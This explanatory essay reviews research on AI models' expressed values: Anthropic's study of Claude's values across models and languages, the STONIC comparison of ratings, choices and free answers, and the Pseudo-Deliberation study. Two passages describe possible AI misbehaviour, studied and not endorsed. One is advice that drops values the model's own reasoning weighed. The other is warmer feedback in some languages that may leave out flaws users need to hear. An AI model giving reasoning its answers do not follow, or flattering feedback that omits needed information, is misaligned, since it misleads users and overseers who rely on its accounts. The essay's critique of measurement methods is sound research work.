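In its July 2026 study, Anthropic compared models using real conversations and statistical controls. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 pairs of model and language. Dutch counts as much as English in this sample, so the averages don't describe Claude's typical conversation.

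The researchers grouped the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild* by hand into 339 broader ones. Claude marked which of these appeared in each conversation and recorded the user's values, the task and the topic.

#### How an axis arises

Anthropic reduced the 339 labels to four axes according to which values tend to appear together. A common technique for this is principal component analysis, which Ye and colleagues used to find their five factors. Four labels are enough to show how it produces an axis. Suppose that *warmth* and *encouragement* have a correlation of 0.5 across conversations, that *accuracy* and *transparency* do too, and that every pairing of a label from the first two with one from the last two has a correlation of −0.2. The technique looks for the weighted sum of labels that varies most from one conversation to the next. Here, with every label on a standard scale, it is

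(warmth + encouragement − accuracy − transparency) / 2.

This sum is the axis. Warm, encouraging answers score high on it, and accurate, transparent ones score low. Its variance is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9, and the four labels have a total variance of 4, so this one axis captures 48% of the variation.

Anthropic's axes have these values at their ends:

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
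| Deference and caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth and rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth and brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor and execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization |

An axis groups labels that occur in the same conversations, whereas a tree usually groups them by meaning. Each label has a weight on every axis, so nobody has to assign it to a single parent. *Transparency*, for example, counts toward both rigor and candor, and *accommodation* toward both deference and brevity.

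But an axis loses information that separate counts would keep. An answer that is both warm and rigorous can land at the same midpoint as one that is neither. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news article on the study, reports that more deference went with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

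This is possible because an axis can contrast two groups of labels that aren't negatively correlated. If the correlations of −0.2 in the example were +0.1 instead, the same contrast would still have a variance of 1.3, or 33% of the total. It would be the second axis, after one on which all four labels increase together. A name like "depth vs. brevity" therefore suggests a trade-off that may not exist.

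#### Differences between models

Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. In effect, a conversation counts as warm only if it is warmer than one would expect for such a request from such a user. The researchers then averaged each model's positions, measured in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations:

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
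|---|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | 0.14 toward deference | 0.09 toward deference | 0.24 toward caution |
| Warmth and rigor | 0.17 toward warmth | 0.10 toward rigor | About 0.07 toward rigor |
| Depth and brevity | 0.14 toward brevity | 0.08 toward brevity | 0.23 toward depth |

The figure of 0.07 follows from the others because, with equal samples, the three positions on an axis should sum to about zero, as they do in the other two rows. By that figure, Opus 4.6 is slightly more rigorous than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's text describes Opus 4.7 as leaning furthest toward rigor. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution.

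The labelling tool also described how Claude expressed each value. Opus 4.7 more often warned about risks without being asked and challenged false assumptions. Sonnet 4.6 affirmed users' ideas, joked and offered comfort, while Opus 4.6 got straight to the point.

With about 100,000 conversations per model, these differences are far too large to be sampling error, but as Anthropic points out, they are small compared with the variation between conversations. The widest gap, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Squaring and averaging the three positions on that axis gives 0.028, so differences between the models account for less than 3% of the variation in caution. It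 is therefore fair to say that Opus 4.7 leans toward caution on average, but this is little help in predicting how cautious any one conversation will be.

The controls may also remove too little or too much of the users' influence on the results. They may remove too little because users choose their model, and two requests in the same category can differ in difficulty or stakes. If people bring riskier decisions to Opus 4.7, those decisions explain some of its caution. The controls may remove too much because a user who gets a warm reply may become warmer in the next message, and controlling for the user's warmth then hides part of the model's own effect. Giving all three models the same opening messages would avoid both problems.

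#### Differences between languages

Claude's values varied most between languages on two axes, warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most candid in Dutch, often admitting its errors, and leaned furthest toward execution in Indonesian. The other two axes, deference versus caution and depth versus brevity, varied less. Claude was most deferential in Arabic, where it leaned toward brevity, and most cautious in English, where it leaned toward depth.

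A difference in labels between languages could come from Claude's answers or from the scorer. According to The Decoder, the scorer was Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three models under study. If it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, it will rate Claude's Hindi answers as warmer than Hindi speakers would. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the scorer on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Because translation keeps the content the same, a change in the labels points to the scorer or the translation. Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

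### The other 85 percent

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values, and The Decoder specifies that this is the variation left after the controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and counted equally, any four axes would capture about 4/339, or 1.2%. The axes therefore reflect a real pattern, but they don't capture most of what distinguishes one conversation from another.

Some of the remaining variation is probably labelling noise. If the scorer labelled every conversation twice and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.6, about 40% of the variation would be noise that no axis could explain. The four axes would then capture 15 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or a quarter. Another part must come from chance in how Claude words an answer, and from details of the request that the task and topic categories miss. Researchers could estimate these parts by relabelling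 the same conversations and having Claude answer the same requests again.

The remainder would be real differences in values that don't line up with the four axes. On each axis, some 250 to 280 of the values contribute less than the average, so a few dozen values largely determine a model's position. Anthropic proposes profiling models before and after release, but if a new model began to express *dominance* in 1% of conversations, its positions on the axes would hardly move. The four axes are useful for describing a model's general manner, but developers who want to catch rare and serious changes should monitor the individual labels too.

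### Do staff and user impressions validate the axes?

Anthropic notes that its results match what people say about the models. Users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and staff describe it as relatively transparent, honest and humble. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as warm, honest and prosocial in its launch post. Anthropic takes this agreement as a sign that the method tracks something real about how the models behave.

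That is a reasonable but limited check. If the axes had made Sonnet 4.6 the coldest of the three, there would have been something wrong with the labels. But The Decoder objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check. This seems right, because staff know what character the developers were aiming for and users may have read the launch post.

The test is also easy to pass. A random guess at which of three models is the warmest will be right a third of the time, and a researcher who looks for matches afterwards can choose which impressions to cite. For example, the launch post called Sonnet 4.6 honest as well as warm, but Opus 4.7 is the one that leans toward candor, the end of the axis that includes *honesty*. The post and the result don't strictly conflict, since the axes only compare models with each other, but they show that a general impression only loosely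 constrains the result.

A stricter test would have people read pairs of answers to the same request, without knowing which models wrote them, and say which answer is more cautious. Before the test, the researchers would write down the ranking they expect. Even a perfect result would validate only the description of the answers. Readers and scorers both respond to wording, so their agreement can't show whether a model that sounds cautious also makes cautious choices.

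### Ratings, choices and free answers

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues examined whether different tasks give the same picture of a model's values. They took 5,144 situations from four existing collections, which cover social situations, everyday dilemmas, short moral choices and conflicts over the use of AI. They put them to 35 model configurations, 20 of them trained to follow instructions and 15 "base" models without that training. Each configuration faced the same situations in three forms:

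- **Isolated ratings.** The model reads one possible response at a time and says how much it is "like me", using six fixed phrases.
- **Forced choices.** The model reads two responses and picks one, then sees the same pair in reverse order.
- **Free answers.** The model sees no options and writes briefly what should be done and why.

The reversal was necessary because the order of the options changed the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Some models favored the first option and others the second, with the share of first-option choices ranging from 39% to 66%. A researcher who used only one order could mistake this order effect for a value.

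#### Ratings predict choices

To see whether ratings predict choices, Chetvergov and colleagues scored each choice as 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the other and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Random choices would average 0.5. They averaged the scores within each collection, then averaged the four results so that the largest collection, with 3,000 situations, counted no more than the smallest, with 104.

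Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to calculate a score. Ten of these had usable data for at least 80% of each collection, a statistically significant result, and an effect that didn't depend on any single collection. The median score among those ten was 0.73.

"Ten of 17" understates the finding. The other seven also scored above chance in all four collections, and significantly so overall. They seem to have failed mainly because too many of their answers didn't follow the required format. Most of the 18 configurations without a score were base models, which often can't follow such instructions. Chetvergov and colleagues rightly treat these results as missing, because failure to follow a format doesn't show that a model's values are inconsistent.

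#### Free answers look different

The researchers also calculated a profile of Schwartz's ten values for each task and compared the order of the values:

| Tasks compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. The models also completed one of Schwartz's questionnaires, and the resulting profile had a correlation of only 0.04 with the free answers. Studies that infer a model's values from a questionnaire alone may therefore be a poor guide to what it writes.

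Some of the drop in correlation from 0.73 to 0.43 is probably due to the scorer, so these correlations don't prove that models change their values between tasks. Ratings and choices concern the same written responses, so any mistake in how the scorer labels those responses affects both profiles alike and makes them more similar. The free answers are new texts, and the main scorer found no value in nearly half of them.

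#### Why the authors keep the profiles separate

Averaging the three profiles would hide how they differ. In a situation about divorce, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose, it preferred another response in every comparison, whatever the order of the options. When it answered freely, it recommended getting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. Across all situations, its top two values were stimulation and benevolence in the ratings, self-direction and benevolence in the choices, and security and achievement in the free answers, so an average would not describe any of the three profiles.

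Each task also measures something different. A high rating shows that the model endorses a response when nothing competes with it, but not that the model would still pick that response if it had to give up another. A "security" label on a free answer shows only that a particular scorer found security there. Chetvergov and colleagues would merge the profiles only if the same situations gave similar profiles in different tasks, with enough labelled answers in all four collections. No configuration had enough labelled answers in all four, so they regard a shared profile as unproven, not disproved.

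They also trained simple predictors on the models' internal activity. These predicted a model's forced choices before it had written anything, with a median accuracy of 0.73 among the instruction-trained models (0.5 is chance). But predictors trained on one collection did worse than a chance baseline on the others. These results only weakly support the idea that one general value guides a model's choices everywhere, and even a successful prediction wouldn't show what caused the choice.

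These findings are all based on one answer per prompt, generated with randomness switched off. The many situations compensate for this when the claim is about a model's average, but they don't show how often its answer to a single case would change if it were asked again.

### From stated inclinations to advice

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (May 2026) makes a closer comparison, between a model's answer about which values its advice should encourage and the advice it then gives. Rakshit and colleagues built 4,941 requests for advice from 1,194 existing scenarios. GPT-4o rewrote each scenario, sometimes three or more times, to emphasize different concerns without naming any value. Four models first indicated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. They then wrote the advice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning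 in four steps.

The two-pass automatic judge, made of two GPT-4.1 models, agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples. Two people agreed at 0.75 on which values were present and at 0.81 when they also recorded direction. The judge was useful, but it was clearly less consistent with human labels than a second person was.

The table shows how well the advice matched the stated inclinations in 500 scenarios, where 1 is a perfect match.

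| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning before answering made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it usually kept security and universalism. Rakshit and colleagues call this *pseudo-deliberation*, the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour. They suggest that training may teach models to favour socially acceptable values in their final answers.

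"Pseudo" may be too harsh, because people who deliberate well also consider things and then set them aside. If a model's reasoning considers whether the user's reputation is at stake and concludes that it isn't, its advice doesn't need to mention reputation.

The measures of the gap also treat a value that the advice leaves out as if the advice had discussed it neutrally. Suppose a model's stated inclinations are to encourage six of the ten values in its advice and stay neutral on the other four, but its short answer encourages only three of the six and discourages none. The second measure, the distance between the two profiles, counts each omission as one step and each reversal, from encouraging to discouraging, as two, then divides the total by 20, the largest possible. This model would score 3/20, or 0.15. GPT-4o's actual distance was 0.17. Its advice may therefore have contradicted its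 stated inclinations quite often, or it may mostly have been too short to include them all. Publishing omissions and reversals separately would show which.

Rakshit and colleagues also tried to bring GPT-4o's immediate advice closer to its stated inclinations. When other models compared the two and rewrote the advice, the match rose from 0.45 to 0.58 after two rounds. Correcting the reasoning instead of the advice barely helped. The same judge guided the rewriting and scored the result, which could have inflated the gain, but in blind comparisons people also preferred the rewritten advice about two times in three.

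### Adaptation or inconsistency?

A natural reply to these findings is that values should vary with context. A good doctor can have stable values and still be gentle with a frightened patient and blunt with a careless colleague. Anthropic says it wants Claude to have "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually", so a model with the same value profile in every context would fall short of that aim.

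The reply could explain why Claude is warmer in some languages, but not why a model changes its choice when two options swap places, since the order gives no reason to prefer either. It also does little to explain the gap between GPT-4o's inclinations and its advice, because both concerned the same situation; the better defence there is that the tasks differ.

Researchers can separate adaptation from inconsistency by first listing which features of a situation should affect a model's answers, such as the stakes or the user's expertise, and which should not, such as the order of the options. They then change one feature at a time and sample many answers. Suppose a model advises caution in 80% of answers when a user might lose a house and in 30% when the user might lose ten euros. The model is adapting to the stakes if rewording the request changes these figures by only two or three points,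 but it is inconsistent if rewording changes them by 40 points, even if each answer sounds sensible.

Language is a harder case because people disagree about whether it should matter. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), writing as a product manager for multilingual software, argues that giving every language the rigor of English would also be a bias. But she thinks some of the variation is almost certainly an artefact of the text developers happened to collect. Anthropic also suspects that uneven training data contributes to the variation, and says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable.

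Claude's tone may vary more across languages than its opinions do. The magazine The Argument asked several AI models survey questions in six languages, including Hindi, Arabic and English, and mostly got the same liberal, secular answers. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, since a model can give the same opinion warmly in one language and drily in another, but it suggests testing tone and content separately.

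Anthropic imagines two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. To test this, a researcher could plant five serious flaws in a plan, have fluent speakers translate it, and ask Claude for feedback 50 times in each language. If the Hindi answers are warmer but answers in both languages point out four or five of the flaws, Claude is adapting its tone, and Hindi speakers can say whether they like it. If the Hindi answers point out only two, the warmer feedback is leaving out information those users need, and it would be hard to defend calling that cultural adaptation.
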